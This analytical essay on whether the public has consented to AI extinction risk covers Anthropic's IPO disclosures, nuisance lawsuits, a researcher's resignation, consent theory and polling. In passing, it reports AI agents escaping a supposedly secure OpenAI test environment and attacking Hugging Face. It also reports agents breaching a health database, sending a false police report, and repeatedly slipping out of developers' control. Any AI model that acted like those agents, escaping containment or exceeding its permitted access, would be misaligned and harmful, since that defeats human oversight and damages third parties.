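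Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, pointed to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments in the footnotes and to unaudited financial results for 2026. He feared that workers, small investors and retirees would suffer if the company couldn't pay its bills. But the SEC can stop a sale only if the disclosure is false or incomplete, not because the investment is a bad one.

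Warren and Scherer do expose a weakness in the idea that every investor chooses the risk. A pension saver may own Anthropic shares because a fund manager bought them or the fund tracks an index that includes the company. She has probably never seen the prospectus. She is still in a better position than someone with no shares, since her fund can sell and sue, but she hasn't personally accepted the risk.

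On the day Warren wrote her letter, three Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Anthropic and four other companies to list, by 11 November, any incidents in which they had lost control of their models. They also asked the companies to report any later incident within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Legislators need facts like these to decide whether to pass a law. A prospectus may contain some of them, but the company selects them for prospective investors.

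### Two readers of the same sentence

Suppose a dentist reads the prospectus's sentence about existential risks and buys 100 shares for $8,300. His sister reads the same sentence in a newspaper and buys none. He could have declined to buy, waited for a lower price or sold the shares a week later. If the prospectus was misleading and the shares lose value, he can sue for up to the $8,300, provided he paid no more than the offer price. She has no claim under the 1933 Act because she bought nothing.

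Direct Message News writes that "nobody can buy out of the downside." The baker can't opt out of the danger from the company's systems or demand payment for bearing it.

Anthropic does have a legal duty to consider people like the baker. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so she can't. Shareholders of a listed company must hold at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, to sue. At the offer price, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares.

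Even the dentist has little say in what the company does, and he can sell his shares much more easily than he can change the company. Each of his shares carries one vote, but the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors, and he has no vote on those seats.

He also can't opt out of the extinction risk, which is the subject of the most alarming sentence in the prospectus. The law gave him a choice only about his money. Keeping his $8,300 would have protected his savings from a fall in the share price, but he would still have faced the same chance of dying as his sister.

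An investor's purchase also doesn't show how he weighs the danger of extinction. Suppose he expects that, if humanity survives, each $83 share will be worth $120 in ten years, while $83 in government bonds would grow to $110. The shares are the better investment whether he puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, because extinction would make both worthless to him. The 17% rise on the first day is therefore very weak evidence that investors thought extinction unlikely, and no evidence that they found it acceptable.

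### How the warning protects Anthropic

The risk section helps Anthropic legally, mainly in future disputes with shareholders. If an AI disaster makes the share price collapse, shareholders will find it hard to argue that the company hid the possibility. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist whom Ortutay quotes, praised American markets for making companies set out risks clearly so that people can decide whether to take part. That fairly describes what the section does for someone deciding what to do about the shares.

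Its wording reflects this purpose, repeatedly explaining how a danger could harm Anthropic's business. Anthropic told investors, for example, that a serious incident involving another company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". The cover directs readers to the risks they should consider "before buying shares". Readers worried about their survival have to work out what these financial warnings mean for them.

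Companies also have reason to include too much. Nobody sues over a disclosed risk that never materialised, so lawyers tend to list everything they can think of. The State of AI argued before the filing that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that a document signed by its officers and directors would be different. Signing does expose them to liability for a false statement. But the risk of leaving something out encourages them to add warnings, and the wish to sell shares encourages them to soften those warnings. The sentence about humanity looks like a compromise, because it is alarming but attributes the alarm to others.

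A warning can also be misleading if it describes a known event as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed shareholders to pursue a claim of this kind against Google's parent company, Alphabet. They alleged that Alphabet had warned investors that security problems might harm it but had not mentioned that it had already found one. This may be one reason Anthropic said that people had already circumvented its safeguards, not just that they might.

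### The suit by Public Citizen and three other groups

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Their complaint begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. The plaintiffs also mention agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

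Their claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law covers far more than disputes between competitors. Its ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff sue over violations of other laws, so a business that creates a public nuisance may also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

A public nuisance harms health, comfort or property across a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, as blocking a highway or fouling a river does. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the idea to three companies that had sold lead paint or whose predecessors had. It held them responsible for the paint in homes built before 1951 because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. That ruling helps plaintiffs who want to treat a hazardous technology as a nuisance. Courts elsewhere have been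 less willing to apply the idea this way, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about opioid painkillers in 2021.

The branch on unfair practices is vaguer, and California's courts have used several tests for it. Under one, a judge weighs the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the conduct. Another requires a link to a policy already in legislation. A third, taken from federal law, depends partly on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The plaintiffs would probably do best on that part of the third test, since a warning doesn't enable an individual to avoid the harm. But under the first and third tests, the companies could point to the benefits of AI.

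The plaintiffs write that the companies "must be stopped" and ask for an injunction, a court order that requires someone to do something or to stop. A judge who agreed would still have to choose what to stop. An order against testing powerful agents on internet-connected computers would be fairly easy to describe and enforce. An order against developing any more capable system would address the plaintiffs' fears much more directly, but it would put a single trial judge in charge of a large part of the industry.

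### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. Besides the remarks by Altman and Amodei, they cite Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". They also cite Anthropic's passage on insurance and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

Much of this evidence was in interviews, blog posts and a securities filing, whereas plaintiffs in older cases about dangerous products often had to search company archives for similar evidence.

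The quotations vary in strength. Musk made his remark in 2014, years before he had an AI company of his own, and Altman's early warnings came before OpenAI existed, but the remarks still bear on what each man knew when he started his company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke more mildly, of "many important concerns" and of keeping humanity in control, so the evidence against Meta is weaker.

The plaintiffs also need to show that the danger is real. The companies' warnings are good evidence of what the companies believed, but an executive's estimate of the risk proves little by itself. The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and say that science and independent experts support the warnings. Anthropic's statements about how its models behaved in tests should be more useful to them than executives' estimates, since experts can examine the results.

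Using warnings this way may discourage people from giving them. An executive who has read the complaint might reasonably say less in the next interview. The law already addresses a similar problem after accidents. If a landlord repairs a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, a rule meant to encourage repairs. Warnings given before an accident have no such general protection, and it would be odd to give them one, because a landlord who told tenants that the stair was broken and left it that way could then keep the best evidence of what he knew out of court.

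But securities law requires a listed company to keep telling investors about its material risks, even if those statements cause it trouble in another court. If Anthropic's leaders stopped giving interviews about extinction, they would still have to decide what to tell shareholders.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate case against OpenAI in the same court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also uses the Unfair Competition Law, and it cites the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials seek the abatement, or removal, of a public nuisance. Unlike private plaintiffs, the state can seek financial penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

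Bonta focuses on the July escape. He alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. He says OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, and that it had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits some safeguards while testing its models. He also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

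Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years, which supports his argument that it should have foreseen one. He also says the company repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it tested its models in secure surroundings under constant watch. If he is right, OpenAI warned people of the danger while falsely reassuring them about the precautions, which might leave them less careful than they would otherwise have been.

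Bonta argues that governments, businesses and members of the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a company's unsafe experiments. This claim covers dangers that people can guard against. A hospital that hears about escaped agents can hire security staff, and a small firm can take its records offline, but on Bonta's view these precautions aren't their responsibility.

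His argument makes economic sense where the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply than the businesses at risk can. If a million businesses each spent $1,000 on extra protection, they would spend $1 billion in total. A properly sealed testing environment might cost OpenAI a small fraction of that, and would also protect businesses that never heard the warning. OpenAI could reply that everyone connected to the internet needs good security anyway, because human criminals attack them too. That is true, but it justifies only the ordinary cost of security, not any extra cost OpenAI's experiments create.

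### The companies' answers and the plaintiffs' obstacles

As of 5 December 2026, it was too soon for a ruling in either case on whether the claims were sound. Formal answers were not yet due, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond.

Amodei gave part of Anthropic's general answer when he rang the Nasdaq opening bell, saying the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would stay under human control. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. A judge might give such promises some weight if the company had a record of keeping them.

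But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that most of this slowdown must be industry-wide, because Anthropic won't slow down alone. He also thinks the central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. He reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. The plaintiffs could use that to argue that a court order is necessary, since no company will stop voluntarily while the others continue. Anthropic could use the same facts to argue that stopping five American companies would mainly help developers outside the reach of California courts.

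Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, such as the four groups, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to spend resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it wasn't simply preparing a lawsuit. A group that already campaigned about AI might struggle to show that a particular company's conduct made it spend anything extra. The attorney general doesn't need to show any loss.

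The groups face a further obstacle because most of the harm they fear hasn't happened. Courts do sometimes forbid a nuisance in advance, but they generally want proof that serious harm is likely, and a 10% chance of catastrophe may not count as likely. That rule makes sense for an unpleasant smell, which a judge can stop once it starts, but it works badly for extinction, because by the time the harm was certain it might be too late to prevent it. A judge could accept a lower probability because the harm is so large, but the experts will disagree even about that lower figure.

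California has an easier case because it can start with an attack that has already happened. OpenAI might respond that it has since repaired its testing environment and that an injunction would be pointless, but the alleged total of more than 80 failures would make that harder to believe. Even if California won, a judge could order better testing without deciding whether OpenAI may build systems that its chief executive once thought might end the world.

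The companies will probably also argue that decisions of this size belong to legislators. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complicated economic policy. But in 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that a practice is protected from a claim of unfairness if the legislature has permitted it, but not if the legislature has merely failed to forbid it. An AI company therefore can't win just by pointing out that no statute bans what it does.

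### Could the companies claim that the public accepted the risk?

The companies might try to use their warnings in their own defense, arguing that people who heard them assumed the risk. Under section 3515 of California's Civil Code, which states the volenti maxim, a person who consents to an act "is not wronged by it". But under section 3513, a private agreement cannot override a law that exists for a public reason. Even if every ChatGPT user had signed a form accepting the danger, OpenAI would have trouble using the forms against the attorney general, who is suing on behalf of the public.

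The defence is also poorly suited to the injunctions that both sets of plaintiffs want. Defendants normally raise it against people who were hurt and are asking for money. An injunction concerns what a company will do next, and someone who put up with a danger last year can object to it this year.

To show that people understood and accepted the danger, a defendant would need to argue that its warnings were clear and serious, but it would prefer to call the same danger speculative to defeat the nuisance claim. American courts let a defendant make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, though a judge or jury may still hold the inconsistency against it.

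The defence could matter more in a later claim for damages by survivors of an AI disaster. Suppose a runaway system shuts down a hospital and injures two patients, the Denver dentist and his sister, the baker. They sue Anthropic, which can show only that she once read a newspaper. He had the prospectus, bought shares anyway and hoped to profit from the company's success. His complaint seems a little weaker than hers. But the risk he accepted was losing $8,300, and selling his shares the day before would not have kept the hospital running.

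## The public response to the warnings of September 2026

Seven weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, one of its researchers resigned with a warning that spread much further than any earlier one. Most of the people at risk have never bought a share in an AI company or sued one, so if they have accepted the danger, the only evidence is how they reacted, or failed to react, to warnings like this one.

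### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

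Coxon thought researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

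Hubinger gave a lower figure than Amodei's 25%, but unlike Amodei, he specified extinction and a time period. His figure is still only a personal estimate.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Views count how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it. Even if every view had come from a different person, about 98% of humanity would not have seen Coxon's post on X.

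Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", City AM reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei went further in an essay published on 12 September, calling on the industry to pace its development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo interprets this as agreement about the danger but disagreement about who should control the response.

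Journalists were divided. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, blamed billionaires who profit from panic, and noted reports that Coxon had spent only weeks or months at Anthropic. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thought such warnings could advertise the technology's power. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, but was still furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he complained that employees were announcing what was, by their own account, a weapon of mass destruction, and had no intention of stopping.

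The more important evidence came from Hubinger and others who still worked at Anthropic, so the case does not depend on Coxon's word, and his short time there matters less.

### Had the public already been warned?

Anthropic could fairly say that none of this was secret. Altman's blog post was 11 years old, and the one-sentence statement had been public since May 2023. Many people had evidently heard something about the risk. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were already concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In YouGov's latest survey, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

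Others had heard the warning and dismissed it. Axios wrote in February 2024 that most people ignored or dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity because it seemed too ludicrous to be true. These people had notice in the sense that they were in a position to know of the danger. But the defence of assumption of risk requires that a person appreciate the danger, and someone who takes a warning for science fiction or advertising hasn't done so.

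The public also learned in September, from Hubinger, that a leading company had no plan to prevent extinction. Earlier warnings had mostly been that experts feared it, so people could be shocked by the news without having ignored those warnings. Similarly, tenants whose landlord has told them that buildings sometimes burn down have notice of fire, but they can still be shocked when his electrician says that the wiring in their own building is dangerous and nobody knows how to repair it.

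In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, suggests that the attack, along with worries about jobs and data centres, made people more willing to listen to the warnings.

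Coxon alleged that executives chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and "express fear privately", which would weaken the companies' claim to candour. Amodei's 25% doesn't fit that description very well. The prospectus fits it better, because it attributed the fear of extinction to other people. If Coxon is right, the public had notice of a milder danger than the one the executives thought they were creating.

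### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

After September, an AI company could argue that people who follow the news can no longer claim ignorance, and that those who heard the warning and went on with their lives have accepted the risk. This is an argument from tacit consent, meaning consent given by silence or conduct.

John Locke made the best-known argument of this kind in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He believed that governments get their authority from consent, but he knew that hardly anyone had formally given it. He argued that anybody who uses a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there, whether they own land, lodge for a week, or are "barely travelling freely on the highway".

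Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government's laws even by using its roads. He was explaining why people must obey public laws, not why a private firm may endanger them, so his argument doesn't show that people consent to the risks of AI by living in a society it has enriched. He also held that nobody can consent to another person's arbitrary power over his life. He did accept that an officer could order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, so on his view a government could demand terrible risks for the public good. An AI company has no such authority, and couldn't get it from people's use of roads.

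David Hume replied to the argument in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave his country, so his staying does not show consent. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping overboard and drowning. It would be absurd to say that this man freely consents to the captain's rule by remaining.

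A person who objects to the risk from AI has fewer options than the peasant, who might have learned French and moved abroad. She would face the same danger in any country.

Hume thought people should usually obey governments, whether or not anyone had agreed to, because society could not survive otherwise. He therefore did not conclude that the captain had no authority. A company could similarly defend itself by citing the good that AI will do, but it would then be weighing benefits against harms and would have given up the claim that people consented.

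### When silence counts as agreement

Silence can be real consent. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change as surely as if they had voted for it. A member who had dozed off would not have agreed, even though he was silent too.

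Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their consent. They must also have a definite period and an easy way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much.

No one asked the public for consent in September 2026. Coxon was resigning, Hubinger was backing him up, and Anthropic was defending its record. People who read all of this and did not respond had no reason to think they were answering a question. If Anthropic had announced that it would build its next models unless enough people objected, silence would have been some indication of consent, at least among those who saw the announcement.

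The companies set no deadline for objections either. When an American government agency proposes a rule, it normally gives a closing date for comments and can't issue the final rule before then, but the AI companies kept working throughout. Since there was no deadline, somebody who said nothing in September and joined a protest in November was not too late.

People could easily find ways to object, such as cancelling a subscription, signing a petition or posting on X. The scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. However, Simmons also requires people to know which forms of objection will be accepted, and no company has said how many cancelled subscriptions or angry posts it would treat as a refusal. One of Newport's readers wrote of being "appalled, but feeling powerless", and people often stay silent for that reason without agreeing.

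The companies' case is much stronger on whether people can object without serious hardship. In a democracy, people can usually sign a petition at little risk, and most could give up a chatbot without much difficulty. But an office worker whose manager insists on AI tools may risk her job by refusing to use them, and according to paddo, Coxon left before his first Anthropic shares vested. Most objectors face nothing that serious, let alone the drowning in Hume's example, but objecting doesn't remove them from the risk of extinction.

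So silence in September met one of the four conditions fairly well and another in part. Much of the public was not silent anyway.

### Using a chatbot

What people do may be better evidence of consent than their silence. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to try it. In 2024, Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, answered the argument that this amounts to consent. She wrote that many users don't know the technology's downsides, and that people often adopt products they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work, citing her own account on X as an example. She also argued that a person who consents to using an AI system has not consented to the larger project of building artificial general intelligence, a machine that could outdo people at almost everything.

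Her point about pressure applies to some users more than others. A freelance translator who takes up AI because clients now expect lower prices has little choice. But it would be an exaggeration to say that someone who freely asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe is coerced. If he read the news in September 2026, he also knew more about the risk than before.

Even the happiest, best-informed user of an AI product does not, by using it, consent to the project of building superintelligence. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, notes that lending someone a car for an errand doesn't authorise every journey. According to City AM, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low, and said his concern was superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems help to build their successors. On his account, a customer who accepts the current model has therefore accepted something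 that is unlikely to kill anyone.

Anyone who pays $20 a month to a company that is openly trying to build superintelligence is helping to fund the project, but that is different from agreeing to be put at risk by it. People pay taxes towards weapons without agreeing that anyone may test them nearby, though taxpayers have less choice about paying. A company might answer that its customers know where their money goes. That is a reasonable criticism of a subscriber who thinks the project may kill everyone, and it might weaken his complaint a little, but his payment couldn't affect his neighbours' complaints.

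Many of those neighbours don't use AI at all. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of 1,090 American adults surveyed in November 2025 said they never used it in their everyday lives, down from 51% that April. If a company counted using AI as consent, it should presumably count never using it as refusal.

Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Growing use is therefore not even a reliable sign that people like AI.

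### What Americans told pollsters

Polls have an advantage over silence and subscriptions because pollsters ask people a question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of American adults in February, well before Coxon resigned. AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's polling organisation, asked adults a similar question in September and published the answers on 8 October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report them in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

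| AI is developing | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

The two questions were not identical, and Pew recorded people who were unsure. Excluding those people, 75% of respondents in February thought AI was moving too fast, a higher share than in September. Most Americans already disliked the pace of AI before the September warnings, and neither way of counting suggests that the warnings turned the public against it.

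The best-known figure on extinction itself comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll that came out on 30 September. It asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The answers were:

- very concerned, 38%;
- somewhat concerned, 35%;
- not so concerned, 14%;
- not concerned at all, 11%.

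This is where the headline figure of 73% comes from. The wording is weak, because a person could be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. In another September poll, 63% feared that AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Neither figure measures how large people think the risk is, or how large a risk they would accept.

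People may also have been thinking of a different danger from Hubinger's. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Strict controls on who can use a powerful model might satisfy someone in the larger group, but they would do little about a model that nobody can control.

The polls suggest that most Americans would agree to slower AI development and independent safety standards. When Quinnipiac offered four statements about what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that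 they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

Most people are not demanding an end to AI, which is good news for the companies, but the public seems to favour development with conditions. A company whose own head of alignment science says it has no plan for controlling superintelligence would struggle to show that it had met those conditions.

All of these surveys measured American opinion, and even a favourable result would not have been consent. People who answer a pollster are describing their views and haven't been told that their answers will decide anything, and the people the pollster didn't call haven't answered at all.

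The general dislike of AI doesn't seem to come from one pollster's phrasing. Majorities told Pew and AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, and 53% told Quinnipiac University that it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. But people can dislike AI because of its effect on their electricity bills or jobs, and a general rating doesn't separate those reasons from fear of extinction.

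### Data centres and the midterm elections

People can object more powerfully by voting than by answering polls. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, played a prominent role in major races before the November 2026 midterms, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

Unlike a poll response, a vote against a data centre can stop it from being built, but voters may have reasons other than extinction risk. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. Keeping out a data centre may spare a town some local problems, but it doesn't protect residents from extinction, because the company can train the same model in another state.

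As with the mosquito trial in Florida, a vote on a data centre settles only the question on the ballot. It would therefore be wrong to count a vote against a data centre as a vote against superintelligence, or to say that a town accepted a risk of extinction by welcoming one, unless somebody had put that risk to its voters.

### A statement and a lawsuit

Some campaigners want public agreement before anyone develops superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in".

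At present, companies may build superintelligence unless somebody stops them, so public silence lets them continue. Under the statement's rule, silence would instead keep the prohibition in place. That default would be absurd for an ordinary product such as a new bicycle, but it makes more sense for a danger that nobody can escape or undo.

The signatories did not say what would count as buy-in. A company might cite its number of users, and a campaigner might cite a poll. The Institute had its own poll, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that it sampled 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes both people who might one day agree to its development and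 people who never would.

Other members of the public went to court because the companies had offered to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued their makers. They argued that an agreement between rivals to progress more slowly breaks antitrust law and gives subscribers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

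These plaintiffs were concerned about the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They objected to four firms settling the matter among themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Coxon had resigned partly for the same reason, though he wanted a slowdown in development and they were suing over one.

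Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* claims that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise if given the choice. The CBS and Quinnipiac polls suggest a more moderate view. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, agrees that AI could impose existential risks that citizens never agreed to, but he distrusts arguments that treat the public as if it had a single will. The subscribers support his distrust, because they are hard to reconcile with either the claim that "the public" has refused AI or the claim that paying customers have accepted whatever the companies decide.

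Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The large majority for caution is hard to turn into a decision when fewer than a third of voters support any one institution.

### What voters and lawmakers could do with the warning

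The best defence of the warnings is that they let people act together. On this view, Coxon and Hubinger were giving voters and legislators a reason to refuse the risk, not asking anyone to accept it. Hinton has said he hopes to do the same.

Forlini thought Coxon had handled the warning badly. A friend who covers the arts had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini could find no answer in his posts, which named no project to shut down and offered no documents. She expected the posts to cause more anxiety than change. Her criticism is fair in the case of the arts reporter, who could do nothing with the warning by herself. It is less fair in the case of legislators, because they could enact the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon proposed.

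Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, after years of hearings had failed to. The companies responded too, with Altman saying OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, as Garfinkle reported in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026).

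Coxon deserves only part of the credit, since Sanders was already working on his bill and the July attack had alarmed people before anyone resigned. But so much probably wouldn't have happened in one week if insiders had kept quiet. The warning gave people a better chance to refuse, which helped them even though it didn't make them any safer at the time.

It is less clear that the public had the power to refuse. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but disapproval doesn't change the law. Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, and the members elected in November do not take office until January 2027.

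Cambridge's council halted Harvard's riskier experiments while it deliberated, which preserved its power to refuse them. By early December 2026, three months after Coxon's post, Congress had not ordered a similar pause. It can still forbid the next system, but the companies may finish building that system before Congress decides.

People outside the United States have even less power. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, responded to Coxon's post by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that "governments must now step in", whether the fears were justified or mere marketing. Britain can help to negotiate a treaty, but it can't make American companies wait for one. City AM, citing the Financial Times, reported that the British government's AI Security Institute did not get to examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it.
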